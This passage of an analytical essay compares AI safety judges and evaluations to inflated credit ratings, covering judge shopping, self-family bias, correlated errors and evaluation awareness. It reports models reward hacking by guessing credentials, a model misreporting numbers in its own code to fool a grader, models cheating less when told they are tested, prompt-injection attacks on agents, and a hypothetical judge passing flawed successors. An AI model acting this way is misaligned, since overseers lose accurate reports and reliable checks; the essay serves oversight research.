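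This can make a judge lenient even if nobody intends it. Suppose engineers find that a judge flags a lot of harmless behavior, so they adjust it until the false alarms stop. If they study every alarm but seldom look at what the judge passed, they will leave the flaws it missed uncorrected, and the judge may become more lenient with each adjustment.

The main practices that inflated credit ratings all have counterparts:

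| Credit ratings | AI evaluation | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping: the issuer publishes only the favorable ratings | The developer tries several judges or tests and reports the most favorable | A list of every judge and test it tried |
| Catering: the agency loosens its judgment to win business | The developer trains the judge to approve more, or trains the model to satisfy the judge | Scores from a judge that played no part in training |
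| Upward adjustment: the committee goes beyond its model's result | The developer sets aside a bad score or moves the pass mark | The original scores and pass marks, with reasons for each change |

Shopping for a favorable verdict is much cheaper with AI judges, because a developer can run another judge over existing transcripts for far less than the fee for a CDO rating. If each judge misses a flaw 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a developer that tries five judges has a 41 percent chance of finding at least one that misses it.

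The choice of judge affects results. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families compare pairs of answers. Changing the makeup of the judging panel changed 18.5 percent of the outcomes, relative to a panel that weighted every family equally.

The choice of test can matter even more. An outside company, Gray Swan, makes an automated attacker called Shade, which tries to hijack an AI agent by planting instructions in the material the agent reads. In coding tests, an older version of Shade succeeded in 2.7 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 5 and 9.3 percent against Fable 5.1. A stronger version reversed the models' ranking, succeeding in 90.9 percent of attempts against Opus 5 and 56.9 percent against Fable 5.1. An optional safeguard lowered all four figures. Anthropic published both sets of results and said it would make the harder test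 its main one for coding, whereas an issuer shopping for ratings would choose the more favorable assessment.

The risk of catering is greatest when the same kind of judge both trains a model and certifies it. The model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which raises its score without making it safer. In a related case, some of the environments used to train Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login credentials, and related cheating spread to environments it had not trained in. Anthropic removed the faulty environments from later training runs. It also says that, except where marked, its alignment evaluations do not share tools, prompts or detailed scenarios with training. That precaution helps less if models from the same family score both the training and the evaluations.

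The closest example of an upward adjustment involves a test of whether a model can run online influence campaigns. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range Anthropic associates with the second tier of its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared too easy to distinguish between strong models and used simulated people as targets. Those are reasonable objections, and the company disclosed the score. In the same document, it made a stricter judgment of overall alignment risk, raising it from "very low" to "low" after the recent incidents. Griffin and Tang could identify a pattern in CDO ratings because they had hundreds of adjustments to compare, and two decisions are far too few to establish one.

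People can also wrongly override a judge in good faith. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test of Anthropic's next model in which an automated grader marked some of the model's solutions as cheating. The model's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed to have a bug. Closer inspection showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code and that the grader had been right.

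### Judges that prefer familiar answers

An AI judge can be lenient toward a model simply because the two are similar. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine AI judges mark 39 models' answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. The researchers also gave the models the same questions in multiple-choice form to measure each model's accuracy and how often any two models gave the same answers.

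One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model as correct 71 percent of the time and a larger Llama model 67 percent of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, with 51 percent right to the Qwen model's 41 percent. Across all nine judges, models that answered more like the judge got higher marks, with a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. An evaluator therefore can't remove the bias just by choosing a judge from another company, and also has to check how similarly the judge and the model it marks answer.

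Awuni and colleagues isolated the effect of an AI judge belonging to the same family as the model whose answers it judges. Their judges made 9,312 comparisons of answers to 194 prompts, and no judge saw its own answers. On average, a family's answers won 55.1 percent of the available support from a judge in the same family and 48.3 percent from judges in other families. The gap was about the same when the researchers controlled for human verdicts on which answer was better.

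Awuni and colleagues measured this bias by comparing how different judges treated the same family's answers. The Qwen and Yi families each had an advantage of 7.6 percentage points from their own judge. A simpler comparison, of how each judge treated its own family and the others, made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi almost neutral because it didn't account for Qwen's answers being better and Yi's being worse.

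Familiar wording may explain much of this. On average, each piece of text was about twice as predictable to a judge when it came from a model in the judge's own family. Controlling for predictability reduced the family effect by 61 percent, although that does not prove predictability caused the effect. The models in this study were much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a similar bias in judgments of medical answers. Every judge ranked its own answer more favorably than outside judges ranked it, and favored other answers from its model family by about as much. Hiding which model wrote each answer did not remove the bias, and showing the names made it about 8 percent smaller.

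That finding makes one of Anthropic's tests less reassuring. The company checks whether a Claude model grades a transcript more generously when told that Claude wrote it. *Section 4b*, from the outside summary of the Mythos Preview documentation, puts the effect below 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Opus 4.7 to be slightly more lenient when told that the author was Claude. But the test changes only the stated author, so a judge that responds mainly to the text could pass it and still favor transcripts from its own model family.

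### Two judges with the same blind spot

An evaluator can add a second judge, much as investors took comfort from a second rating. The benefit depends on how often both judges miss the same flaw, and the formula for two loans applies here too. If each judge misses a flaw 10 percent of the time, and ρ is the correlation between their errors:

chance that both miss it = 0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

| Correlation (ρ) | Both judges miss the flaw | The judges agree about flawed systems |
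|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 82% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 85.6% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 91% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

A correlation of 0.5 makes a joint miss more than five times as likely as it would be with independent judges. High agreement may therefore mean that the second judge adds little, so it is not reassuring by itself. The same correlation also makes shopping for a lenient judge less useful to a developer, since a new judge is less likely to pass what the last one rejected.

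Evaluators can estimate ρ if they have cases with known answers. Goel and colleagues start from a measure called error consistency:

error consistency = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For two judges with the same error rate, this is exactly ρ. In the table, agreement of 91 percent gives (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. CAPA, the researchers' own measure, also accounts for how confident each model is and whether two wrong answers are the same.

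Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. The paper came out in February 2025, so it doesn't show whether the trend has continued. Errors on exam questions may also be correlated differently from errors about dangerous behavior. An evaluator who assumed the correlations were the same could repeat the mistake of analysts who used data from a housing boom to estimate how mortgage defaults were correlated.

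MINT Research's newsletter *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes a small experiment that tested what happens when the auditor has the same flaw as the model it audits. Researchers used models with a planted habit related to either Italian food or submarines. They gave the models prompts about neither subject and fed the models' internal activity into tools that describe it in words. An AI investigator read the descriptions, and an AI judge scored how accurately the investigator had identified the habit.

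| Model the auditing tool was built on | Accuracy on Italian-food models | Accuracy on submarine models |
|---|---|---|
| Italian-food model | About 0.19 | About 0.7 |
| Submarine model | About 0.57 | About 0.03 |
| Model with neither habit | About 0.65 | About 0.7 |

Each tool detected the other's habit fairly well but its own very poorly. Trivial planted habits may not behave like serious flaws. But if flaws pass from one generation of models to the next, a developer that uses its current model to check its successor could miss the flaws that both models share.

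### Models that recognize a test

Even an unbiased judge can score only the behavior it is shown. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, every judge that reads the transcript will tend to overestimate the model's safety, so their errors will be correlated even if the judges have nothing else in common.

In a task designed to tempt models into cheating, peralice added a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The author did this work in a couple of days and called it very tentative. Fable 5.2 might also have treated the sentence as a hint about what the user wanted, which is different from working out unprompted that it was in a test.

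Anthropic has measured how often, in its automated audit, a model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that both had happened. The share of transcripts that reached 6 was 43 percent for Mythos 5.2, 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema (2026) objected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company offered little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

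Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of the sessions it classifies as tests and in 10 percent of all others. If it classifies 43 percent of audit sessions as tests, the audit will find misbehavior in about 6.6 percent of sessions. The rate in real use will be 10 percent if the model never classifies a real session as a test. An audit could also overstate the rate of misbehavior, because a model may be less careful when it classifies a session as having no real consequences.

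### A judge with no income to lose

The reputation argument applies only to certifiers that have income to lose. An AI judge earns nothing, so the argument gives no reason to expect it to be lenient or honest. The judge's accuracy depends on how people trained and selected it.

Whoever uses the judge, whether a developer or an evaluator, does have a reputation to protect. But blame is even harder to assign than it was with rating agencies, because the developer or evaluator can say that an older judge made the mistake and a better one has replaced it. This may well be true. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and Fable 5.2 by mid-November. If a missed flaw takes three years to cause harm, the judge that missed it will probably be out of use, and its successor will have no comparable record.

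The argument changes if a judge has aims that differ from its users'. It could then gain from passing a flawed system, for example if that led to the release of a successor with similar aims, and it could lose if people stopped relying on it. This case is hypothetical. None of the evidence on biased scoring shows that current judges have such aims, and Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no long-term strategic deception.

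If such a judge expected to lose 18 from a false verdict, like the rating agency in an ordinary year of the earlier illustration, it would be honest whenever it had less than 18 to gain from lying. That might be true of almost every test people gave it. A perfect record on a thousand routine cases would then be weak evidence about the one case where it had much more to gain. A panel of copies would not help if all the copies had the same aims. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among its most capable models at completing hidden side tasks without detection, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. This is evidence about the model's abilities rather than its aims.

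### Checks that nobody could run on a rating committee

AI judges have a large advantage over rating committees because people can experiment on them. An evaluator can plant a known flaw in a model and see whether the judge finds it. A judge that missed 10 percent of flaws would catch all 30 planted flaws in a set of 30 tests only about 4 percent of the time. A few dozen tests can therefore establish a useful level of accuracy, whereas a few dozen AAA bonds would reveal almost nothing about a rating agency.

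But planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, and they cover only problems somebody has thought of. Anthropic says its audit has relatively thin coverage of very long tasks and of situations with several AI agents. Stronger guarantees also take many more tests. Ruling out a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 with similar confidence would take roughly 3,000 planted flaws without a miss.

Evaluators can also rerun a judge with one detail changed. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, the judges picked a different winner in 55.4 percent of cases. Random errors could not have pushed that figure above 50 percent, so the order must have influenced the verdicts. Nobody could have asked a rating committee to forget a deal and vote again with the documents in a different order. Rerunning is less useful for detecting a consistent error, because the judge will repeat it. To rerun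 a judge, outsiders also need the original transcripts and the exact version of the judge, which a developer can withdraw.

Comparing several AI judges can direct people to cases where the judges disagree, but it will not reveal errors they all share. Human verdicts provide a more independent check, though people also disagree about which answer is better. In Awuni and colleagues' study, two trained researchers agreed on only 66.5 percent of the comparisons they both labeled. Where the researchers agreed, the panel of AI judges matched them 57.1 percent of the time, compared with 42.1 percent for always guessing the most common verdict.

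Researchers can also inspect a judge's internal activity. Anthropic's analyses of Mythos 5.1 found signs that it had recognized tests without mentioning it and had knowingly made things up. Researchers could use the same methods to look for reasons a judge left out of its written verdict, whereas investigators of the rating agencies had to search through emails. But researchers often need another AI model to interpret what they find, and the Italian-food and submarine experiment suggests that a model with the same flaw as the judge would be a poor choice. Most outside evaluators also lack the access they need to inspect a developer's private model this way.
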